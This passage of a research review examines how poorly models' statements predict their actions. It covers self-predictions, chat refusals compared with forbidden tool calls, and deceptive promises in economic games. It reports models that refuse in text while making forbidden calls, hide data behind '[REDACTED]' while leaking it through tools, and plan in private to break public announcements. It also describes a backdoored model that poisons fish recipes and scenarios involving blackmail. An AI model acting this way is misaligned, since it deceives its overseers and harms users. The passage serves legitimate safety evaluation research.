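When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behaviour, which is practically useless. For predictions about AI agents in general, the correlation was +0.16. Showing models the exact questions raised the correlations to +0.24 for predictions about themselves and +0.28 for predictions about AI agents in general. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so asking models about themselves was no better or worse than asking about AI agents in general.

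The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated at +0.35 with a given model's behaviour. Averaging gives the other models some advantage, because it cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison tests each model's predictions separately against the behaviour of every model. On this test, a model's predictions about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well (+0.25) as its own (+0.27).

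Measured behaviour was much more useful than any of these statements. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's own behaviour at +0.53. Models predicted themselves better when they saw records of their own behaviour in other situations, reaching +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 from the same records. The useful information was in the records, and models had no advantage in reading their own.

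These results don't entirely rule out self-knowledge. After accounting for how other models behaved, models' predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with their own behaviour. Most of this came from two evaluations, on sycophancy and demographic bias. This correlation could reflect some self-knowledge, or general insight into the questions that wasn't captured by the other models' behaviour. The larger models did not predict themselves detectably better from a description. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with a margin of error (−0.12 to +0.17) wide enough to include a modest gain.

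Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

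A model's more flattering prediction can be the more accurate one. Another of the tests gives models an exam that awards the most points for a wrong answer, to see whether they will choose it. On average, models underestimated how often they would do so by only 2 percentage points, but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31. However, their self-predictions barely helped identify the subjects in which they would choose the wrong answer (+0.02).

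More explicit questions could make the denials worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would take the points 75% of the time, on average. When the researchers spelled out that this meant choosing wrong answers, its prediction fell to zero. The same problem could affect investigators who question a model after a real incident, since their questions are bound to sound incriminating.

### Conversations and agent tasks compared

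Four of the nine evaluations involve agents. Two are based on a test called τ²-bench. In both, the model works at a simulated airline helpdesk with tools that can change bookings, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One evaluation counts forbidden changes, and the other counts how often the model hands the customer over to a human. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would also work. The agentic misalignment evaluation uses Anthropic's scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

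The table gives the correlations from the study's main results. The last column uses only the average behaviour of the other models, without any statements.

| Evaluation | Self-prediction from a description | Exact questions, about "you" | Exact questions, about AI agents | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answers in conversation* | | | | |
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
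| Exam accuracy | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Wrong answers for points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| *Agent tasks* | | | | |
| PropensityBench | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| τ², forbidden changes | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| τ², transfers to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
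| Agentic misalignment | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

Self-predictions from a description were close to worthless in both groups, so acting could hardly make them worse. The groups differed more when models saw the exact questions, with a simple average correlation of 0.31 for the conversational evaluations and 0.14 for the agentic ones. When models had to say which of two described situations would make them more likely to act, the average was about 0.22 in both groups (the researchers didn't use this format for demographic bias). A model can answer such a question without saying that it would misbehave, which may be why this format worked better on the agentic evaluations. However, the models weren't asked a matching question about AI agents in general, so the comparison can't show whether they were drawing on knowledge of themselves.

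Other models' behaviour was also a poorer guide to agent tasks, which suggests that these tasks leave more room for self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool ÷ c)²

r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share would be 1 − (0.6/0.8)², or 44%. The estimates are about 4% for exam accuracy, 10% for taking points for wrong answers, 62% for PropensityBench, 69% for transfers to a human and 97% for forbidden changes to bookings. The share can also be high outside agent tasks, as it was for demographic bias, at 76%.

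The pattern may arise because an exam subject that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, while companies may train their models to weigh a helpdesk customer's demand against the policy in different ways. Each reply also affects what the customer says next, so a small early difference between two models can lead to very different conversations.

Any self-knowledge a model has should therefore be easiest to see in the helpdesk tasks. There is a hint of it in the table, where questions about "you" predicted a model's behavior clearly better than questions about AI agents in general in both τ² evaluations, and in no others. But other models' predictions about themselves matched that model's behavior about as well (+0.24 and +0.21), which counts against special self-knowledge. Each of these correlations is also based on only seven situations per model, compared with 23 for sycophancy.

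The comparison between the two groups is also imperfect because "the exact questions" make up the whole of a conversational test but only the start of most agent tasks. A helpdesk episode can last 40 steps, and a model might know its own tendencies well and still fail to foresee what the customer will say in the tenth message. This explanation is weaker for agentic misalignment, where the models saw the full scenario with all its emails and still predicted rates near zero. Actual rates in the lethal scenario reached 85% for some models.

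The agent results also exclude Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, because neither misbehaved in any agentic misalignment run and so their behaviour had no variation to predict. If these models said that they would never blackmail anyone, they were right, but a correlation can't measure that accuracy. Finally, the two groups test different behaviours, so the lower scores on agent tasks may come from having tools, from longer tasks or from the particular temptations involved.

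Observing models in similar scenarios sometimes predicted their behaviour better than asking them what they would do. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from the general description of agentic misalignment, then observed what the tested models did in them. This method scored +0.56 at predicting behaviour in the original scenarios, better than any other method on that evaluation. It averaged only +0.14 across all nine evaluations.

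### Self-descriptions and ordinary agent work

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used records of agents working on 12 kinds of task, including programming and research, instead of inventing temptations. After correcting for differences between tasks and harnesses, they analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models and derived six traits on which models differ consistently, such as how often they state a plan before acting. They then compared these traits with the models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire.

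The correlations between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models that described themselves as conscientious were hardly more likely to be planners (+0.12). In people, self-reported traits and matching behaviour typically correlate at about 0.30. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found that models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict what they did in later tasks.

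The questionnaire and the traits match only loosely, which could account for some of the weakness. Zhao and colleagues pair extraversion with a trait they call "energetic", which largely measures how often an agent writes phrases like "let me check". A person could be extraverted without using such phrases. Their result shows that a personality questionnaire is a poor way to choose an agent, but a model might still predict its own behavior more accurately if someone asked it directly whether it plans before it acts.

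### When every model makes the same promise

A promise about a particular kind of conduct is more specific than a personality trait. Kang and colleagues, whose three-step measure of the say-do gap appears above, collected such promises in 5,760 runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scenarios covered 12 regulated fields, and the pressure to break the rules included urgency, a manager's insistence and claims that a rule was not legitimate. In every run, the model's opening commitment to comply scored at least 4 out of 5. In the standard set-up, Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

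The promises stayed the same even when behavior changed. In the standard set-up, each model received a description of itself as a compliance-minded assistant and invented memories of resisting pressure. When the researchers removed these, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but it still promised to comply every time.

The strength of the promises may provide a little information about compliance. The average scores were 4.90 for GLM, 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.98 for Gemma, and the models ranked in the same order on compliance. With only three models, however, chance alone would produce the same order one time in six, and few supervisors would act on a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

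The study concerns the models behind agents, but the "deed" was a multiple-choice answer, so these figures are also not evidence about tool use. They show that promises can stay the same while choices vary, even in text. Asking how the model would apply a particular rule might produce more varied and useful answers, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

### When asking does work

Other researchers have found that stated preferences do predict behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar cite five such papers, including one by Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Blandfort and Pawar object that this research has no comparison forecast made without consulting the model, so it can't separate self-knowledge from what AI models have in common. The objection matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, but that person could get an equally good one by asking about AI agents in general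 or by observing a similar model.

A model's answers also predict its behaviour better when the test closely resembles the question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted new choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy on average, but the preferences did not work as incentives when the researchers tested behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games.

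Preferences can still affect what agents do. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports evidence of this from an agentic task that earned a donation, in which models' persistence depended on who would receive the donation. But a preference could have this effect even if the model couldn't report it.

Special training can produce much better self-reports than simply asking. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used versions of a 14-billion-parameter model that had been trained to have a hidden behaviour. One version gave safe recipes for most dishes but added a poisonous ingredient to those for fish. They assumed that such a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and estimated this direction by comparing activations on the training data with those on ordinary prompts. They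 then trained a small add-on that keeps the direction active while the model answers general questions about anything unusual in its behaviour.

The resulting reports revealed the hidden behaviour in all seven versions that had one. An earlier method trains a single add-on using many models, then applies it to new ones. Its results ranged from near-perfect to complete failure. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours that the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of such false reports, but it requires access to the model's internals and its training data. It also identifies only what the model has learned to do, not how often the model will do it in a new situation.

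Another option is to train a model on its own record. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, which learned to predict the behaviour in their records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before it. Models that learned to predict their rates for whole categories of situation got no better at predicting from the exact questions.

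There is also evidence that models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's answer. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept it as intended if he had inserted the pattern for "bread" beforehand. These reports depended on something inside the model, but they were about the present or the immediate past, not what the model would do later.

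That distinction may explain much of the disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report its response to a single prompt because the computation that produces the response also represents it. No single computation represents how often the model gives in to pressure across many situations. The model would have to have learned this as a fact about itself, and ordinary training does little to teach it this. The difficulty doesn't arise when a model is trained to report a single implanted behaviour or when it predicts near-identical choices.

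The disk agent's claim that it never deletes user files does not avoid this problem, because the claim covers many jobs at once. For such cases, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring the behaviour. If that isn't possible, they suggest relying on measurements of a similar model, or showing the model the actual situation and asking what a capable AI agent would do.

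## The same request with and without tools

Models are poor at predicting how often they will misbehave, but a refusal is a more specific statement because it concerns one particular act. Researchers can make the same request in a plain chat and again with tools that could carry it out, then check whether a model that refused in the chat also refrains from the act when it has the tools. These experiments come closest to varying only the model's ability to act, although most also change some of the wording.

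### Matched triples

*Behavior Beyond Text* uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half ask for something harmful, such as a patient's full record without an access request, and half for something harmless. Each request comes in three matched versions: a chat without tools, a version with tools, and a version with tools and adversarial pressure. The model has five tools in each field, for example to retrieve a patient's record, change a grade or make a wire transfer. It can write text, call a tool or do both. No calls are executed. A call is forbidden if it breaks any of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected health information or by leaving the field for an approval number empty.

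The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of chat refusals that fail to carry over to the version with tools:

(harmful requests the model refuses in chat but makes a forbidden call on with tools) ÷ (harmful requests the model refuses in chat)

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and no added pressure, it made a forbidden call on 51.9% of those, or about 150. The second percentage counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high score merely by refusing rarely.

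To judge how informative a chat refusal was, we need to compare conditioned divergence with the rate of forbidden calls on requests the model did not refuse, which we can calculate from the published figures. Qwen made forbidden calls on about 209 requests in all, and 59 of these were among the 95 requests it had not refused in chat. It therefore made forbidden calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of those it had not.

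| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools, if it refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Llama's refusals were more useful than Qwen's, since it was about half as likely to make a forbidden call on a request it had refused. But its figures are the least certain, because the researchers' later experiments with the same model started from unsafe rates of 45% to 61%, compared with 29% here. For all five models except Qwen, the chat refusal improves only probability forecasts, not yes-or-no ones, as with the invented model that gives 20 warnings. For Qwen, a forecaster would expect a forbidden call whether or not it had refused.

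Even this value may come partly from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. Each triple used one of three system prompts. A system prompt that stresses safety can produce both more refusals and fewer forbidden calls, so someone who knew the prompt could partly predict the forbidden calls without reading the refusal.

Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted how models compared with each other once they had tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R had the lowest conditioned divergence, partly because it rarely used its tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. On harmless requests, it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

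Conditioned divergence also counts only changes from refusal to compliance. A model may respond differently to two slightly different chat prompts, so some requests would change in this way even if tools made no difference. A high conditioned divergence therefore doesn't by itself prove that tools made a model more willing to do harm. In three of the five models, the share of harmful requests that led to a forbidden call was smaller than the share the model accepted in chat (17% versus 37% for Gemma). This doesn't mean that tools made Gemma safer, because answering a question isn't equivalent to making a call.

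### The tools or the wording

The system prompt had a large effect on some models. Compared with a neutral prompt, one with safety reminders reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised conditioned divergence from 25% to 49% for Mistral and from 8% to 18% for Command R, but not for the other three models. Adversarial pressure raised it only for Qwen, to 66%, and Mistral, to 35%.

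The effect of the tools is harder to separate from the effect of the request itself. The chat prompts don't mention tools, whereas the matching prompts instruct the model to use particular ones, such as the student-record tool. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the failures specifically to the availability of tools.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) introduced the changes one at a time. They gave harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tasks for testing agents, to eight models whose weights anyone can download. They used only requests that don't hint at a particular tool, and kept the wording of each the same. The averages below are simple means of their results for the eight models.

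| What the model receives with the request | Average refusal rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat instructions | 92% | 73–100% |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools, and an instruction to answer in prose | 77% | 55–89% |
| The same, plus a conflicting instruction to call tools | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools, and an instruction to act | 53% | 10–79% |

Agent instructions alone had little effect on refusals. Refusals fell when the model could see the tools, even though it was told to answer in prose. However, the scoring also changed at that point. In the first two conditions, a second model judged whether the text was a refusal, while in the others a program looked for calls to the tools that would do the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues note that this change and the remaining differences in wording could account for part of the gap.

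The last three conditions use the same scoring, and they show that the instruction to act matters too. With tools, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 55% when it was told to answer in prose and 10% when it was told to act.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared a chatbot with an agent in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using identical prompts and policies. Both models obeyed the rules every time when they could only write, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. Because the text-only responses always complied, they could not help predict when the models would break the rules with tools.

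Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, asked models harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools. The tools could only help the models examine a picture, by zooming in, labelling its contents, reading text or running code on the image. A judge scored the final answers. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average rate of failing to refuse rose from 32% without tools to 38% with them, and the rate rose in every model.

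The prompt's format explains little of this increase. Takehi and colleagues repeated the test on five commercial models with a brief prompt and a detailed one. Adding tools raised the failure rate by about 4 percentage points with either prompt, while changing the prompt shifted it by at most half a point. The information from the tools didn't seem to matter much either. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one, about 34%.

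One proposed explanation for the lost refusals is that a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate after it. Failures increased with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to zoom in. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced the failure rate by 7.6%. Some of the loss of refusals may therefore come from using any tools, even ones that can't change anything in the world.

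### The refusal signal inside the model

*Behavior Beyond Text* also looked for an internal cause. It averaged each model's activations over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The refusal signal is how far a prompt's activations lie along this direction. It weakened with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama.

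A weaker signal predicted a forbidden call in all five models. The measure is AUC, the probability that the signal is weaker in a randomly chosen run with a forbidden call than in one without. Chance is 0.5, and the signal scored between 0.76 and 0.86 across the models. By the same measure, the chat refusals in the table of matched triples would score only 0.54 to 0.61. The comparison is rough, and it favours the signal because the signal comes from the version with tools, just before the model responds.

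To test whether the weaker signal causes the forbidden calls, the researchers restored it to its level in the matching chat. This eliminated 13% of Llama's forbidden calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It eliminated 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few. In most of these cases the model made no call rather than a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden. The signal therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

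Strengthening the signal further also reduced legitimate tool use. At the highest setting that still produced coherent text, Qwen's rate of forbidden calls fell from 54% to 24%, but its use of tools on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. For Mistral, a weaker setting reduced the rate of forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

"Refusal signal" is too strong a name for what they measured. Removing the direction made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more.

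Rodríguez and colleagues' results suggest that models with tools still register that a request is harmful. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them when the models had tools, with AUC scores of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools. The difference was greatest for requests that registered as less harmful, which the models usually refused in chat and often carried out with tools.

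They also found that tools shifted activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions. The weaker signal in *Behavior Beyond Text* might reflect a general change in the activations rather than a specific loss of caution. In seven of the eight models, the signal for harm relied on partly different neurons with and without tools. This supports the argument that text and tool calls are partly separate outputs, but it doesn't show whether training caused the separation. The researchers switched off written reasoning where they could, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before acting.

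### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

In a matched triple, the refusal and the forbidden call come from separate conversations, and the model might not contradict itself within either one. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for contradictions within single runs. They analysed 17,420 runs of six models in six regulated fields. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were at or near the frontier in February 2026. The model had tools in every run, so their experiment doesn't compare acting with chatting.

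A run counts towards their GAP measure if it meets three conditions:

- The model made at least one forbidden call.
- Its final message contains a refusal.
- That message doesn't reveal the personal data that the researchers planted in the records.

With neutral instructions, 2% of Claude's runs on harmful requests and 21% of GPT-5.2's met all three conditions. With safety reminders, 219 runs across the six models, about 5%, still met them.

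A low GAP rate can mean that a model rarely makes forbidden calls, or that it makes them without refusing. For someone reading a refusal, the more useful figure is how often refusals come with a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with one. GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 84% of all its runs in this condition, so a refusal was hardly reassuring. Claude's refusals were much more informative, since only 7% came with a forbidden call, compared with 26% of its runs overall.

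The researchers score the first message after the tool calls have ended, so these refusals are not predictions. In the disk example, they compare the deletion with the closing report. A model might look up a record, find that it is confidential and refuse to pass it on. That run would count towards the measure even though the refusal is sincere, in that the user doesn't get the data. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that some cases may be like this, but argue that the lookup is itself the violation. They also point out that 167 of the 219 cases involved only one forbidden call, which they consider hard to attribute to exploration. But a model that stopped when it saw what it had found would also make a single lookup and then refuse.

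Some runs contain clearer contradictions. In one from *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gemma wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up ID and requested protected health information. In another run, it wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the log contains the call. Gemma may have written the call as an illustration, which the software then treated as real. That would be less sinister, but a harness would still execute the call.

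Cartagena and Teixeira found a different kind of mismatch in GPT-5.2, which sometimes replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the actual details into its tool calls. A supervisor who read only the text would think the model had protected the data.

The automatic scoring may overstate some of the misconduct. The mock tools return all their data whatever the query, and in four of the six fields any call to a tool that accesses sensitive data counts as forbidden. On legitimate requests, the scoring rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Prompts that name the tool are less of a problem here than in the matched triples, because half the prompts describe only a goal. Naming the tool made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose share of runs with a forbidden call was 10 percentage points higher when the prompt did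 so. Its forbidden calls increased in three fields but decreased in employment.

A harness can block a forbidden call, but the model may still attempt it. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that several leading models refused while also proposing unsafe actions, and that preventing execution didn't always end these proposals. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise found no detectable difference in attempts between runs with and without blocking, though their test could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. If nothing harmful happens after a refusal, it may be because the call was blocked, not because the model kept to what it said.

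### How often an objection accompanies a harmful call

In Lumen-bench, Bonás and colleagues tested many more models, 30 in total, on 108 clearly unethical workplace requests in five languages. They varied the kind of social pressure and used two system prompts, for 194,400 trials. The models made a tool call with substantive content in 16,822 trials. In about 1,440 of these (8.57%), the judge found both a harmful call and a refusal or ethical objection. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

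The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, which together account for about half of all the cases, but below 10% for most of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls on the harmful requests, so they have no rate. Gemini, at least, was able to use the tools, since it completed all 110 tasks in a matching set of legitimate requests.

The 8.57% is the share of substantive calls that were harmful and came with an objection. A supervisor reading an objection would need to know the share of objections that came with a harmful call. That share is probably much lower, because the models made no tool call in about 177,000 trials, and many of these presumably ended in a refusal. If even half did, fewer than 2% of refusals came with a harmful call. This estimate pools the models, and a refusal from one of the two Llama models could be much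 less reliable.

The exact frequency also depends on the judge, a model that reads the final text and the tool calls together. One researcher labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with two thirds of the say-do gaps the judge had flagged. Adjusting for the judge's errors in that sample gives an estimate of 12.9%, with an uncertainty range of 4.9% to 24.1%. Three judges from different companies gave similar rates on another sample, between 6.9% and 8.7%, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

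When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those in the say-do category changed something, such as a file or an employee's record, despite the objections. The system prompt made a large difference here too. Harmful actions occurred in 2.8% of trials with explicit ethical instructions and 13.6% without them.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model can also judge whether an action someone else proposes is acceptable. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) compares such judgements with what agents do when they handle a task themselves. In the written version, the model allows, blocks or defers a fixed action. In the interactive version, it must find the relevant information and then act. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent must identify the charge, check that it is a duplicate and confirm that it qualifies for a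 refund.

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. The written judgements were correct in 78% to 98% of cases, while agents succeeded in 31% to 61% of tasks that required a single action. Some of this gap could be due to differences between the cases, so the researchers gave three of the ten model-harness combinations the same cases in both forms. All three scored at least 95% on the written judgements and at most 52% when they had to act.

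The agents generally knew how to make a refund but often didn't check whether they should, so most of their errors came before the action. When agents acted in the single-action tasks, they did so before establishing the necessary evidence 37% to 67% of the time. When they had the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

A model that correctly judges a refund hasn't promised to investigate the next one, so this result isn't a say-do gap. In the interactive task, the agent must also gather the facts itself, and it fails if it refunds the right charge without checking first. Still, the result means that a supervisor can't infer from a model's good answers about hypothetical actions whether it will look for the facts before it acts.

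Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. The three combinations they tested still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, so failing to look was not the main problem. When the requester said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the number of runs with an action fell from 20–23 out of 43 to 6–10. The agents seem to have been more cautious when a person's claim conflicted with the missing record than when the record was only missing.

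The harness also affected the outcome, as Zhu and Cai's warning about configured systems would suggest. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 35% of the interactive cases in one harness and 29% in the other. Qwen3.8-Flash's overall results were closer, at 59% and 62%, but the two harnesses led to different outcomes in 134 of 570 cases.

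## Games and simulated worlds where every move can be scored

In workplace simulations, researchers need a judge or a set of rules to decide whether a tool call was harmful and whether it contradicted the text beside it. Games require less interpretation because players choose from a short list of moves, which researchers can compare with the players' statements. The software can collect a plan, a public announcement, some reasoning and a move at separate points. The rules also fix what each outcome is worth, so researchers can often calculate the best move and check whether the stated reasoning leads to it.

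The moves are themselves short pieces of text, and they affect only the score. The experiments below also don't pair their games with matching conversations, so they can't isolate the effect of acting. They are better suited to comparing kinds of statement, because the same model often makes several kinds before a single move.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

In a game called the Diner's Dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment. The expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth. Each diner's payoff is:

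enjoyment of own dish − (total bill ÷ 5)

If everyone orders the cheap dish, the bill is $10 and each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3. If one of them switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16, or $3.20 each. The diner who switched gets 10 − 3.20 = 6.80, and the others get 5 − 3.20 = 1.80. Switching adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so the diner gains $3.80 whatever the others order. But if all five switch, the bill is $40 and each gets only 10 − 8 = 2.

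A diner who wants the highest payoff therefore has a reason to promise to order the cheap dish, hoping the others will order it, and then order the expensive one. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because the game imposes no penalty for making or breaking them.

### Private plans and public promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had language models play this game and five others in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. Each round has three stages:

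1. Each model writes a private plan. It states the move it intends to make, what it will announce and how it will react to the other announcements. The prompt assures it that the other players won't see the plan.
2. The models announce their moves one after another, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each model sees all the announcements and a reminder of its own plan, then privately chooses its move.

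After each round, the models learn what everyone did and rate how much they trust each other player. They see their own ratings when they plan the next round.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They collected 1,000 moves for each model in each game, using groups in which every player was the same model. Across all the games and models, players broke an average of 49% of their announcements. In about 79% of these cases, the model had already planned a different move from the one it announced.

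Three of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, the El Farol Bar game and the Volunteer's Dilemma, have only two possible moves, so the published figures are enough to calculate how often each statement matched the move. In the El Farol Bar game, a player who goes to the bar gets 10 if fewer than half of the players go and −5 otherwise, and a player who stays at home gets 0. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, every player gets −5.

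| Game | Model | Move matched the private plan | Move matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
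| | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

On average, the models' moves matched their private plans 82% of the time and their announcements 37% of the time, even though the models wrote their plans first.

But a close match doesn't necessarily help a forecaster. The payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time and Claude did so all but once, while Llama ordered the cheap dish about 99% of the time. In the El Farol game, Llama stayed at home in all but one of its 1,000 moves. Anyone who knew these records could have predicted the moves almost perfectly without reading either statement. In the other five rows of the table, where the moves varied more, the plan matched the move 68% of the time and the announcement 51%. To judge how much these statements help predict the moves, one would also need to know how often the models made each move.

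Similarly, Claude kept all its promises in Weakest Link, a game in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it also made the maximum effort every time.

Breaking a promise isn't always selfish, either. Llama's players usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 per round, while GPT-5.2's players, who did the reverse, earned 2.00.

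GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where its announcements matched its moves better than its plans did. It had planned to break only 4.5% of the promises it broke. New information could explain much of this. A player writes its plan before it sees any offers, so one that intends to volunteer has a good reason to reconsider when someone else offers.

Announcements could also become more accurate without any change in conduct. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all its promises in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. It kept ordering the expensive dish throughout, so the other diners were no better off. The gap between its words and actions shrank mostly because it started announcing that it would order that dish.

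The researchers also mixed models within a group. A single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned 0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the others earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and therefore orders the cheap dish when the others promise to. That explanation fits poorly with Llama's results among four Claude players, where it earned 0.02 to their 2.62. Claude's players broke 14% of their announcements in these games, compared with 79% for GPT-5.2's. Judging from the payoffs, Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds, although the Claude players usually announced, truthfully, that they would order the expensive one. False promises therefore can't be the main reason Llama did so badly against Claude.

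The prompts may have affected the results. The planning prompt asks about the intended move and the announcement separately, which could suggest to a model that the two may differ. The final prompt repeats the plan, so a model may follow it partly because it is still in the context. But that prompt also repeats the model's announcement, and the models followed the plan more often than the announcement.

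The players are also told to maximise their payout, and the rules include no penalty for breaking a promise. Agents told to be honest might behave quite differently. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates to estimate how often agents deceive in real use.

### Promises the experimenters assigned

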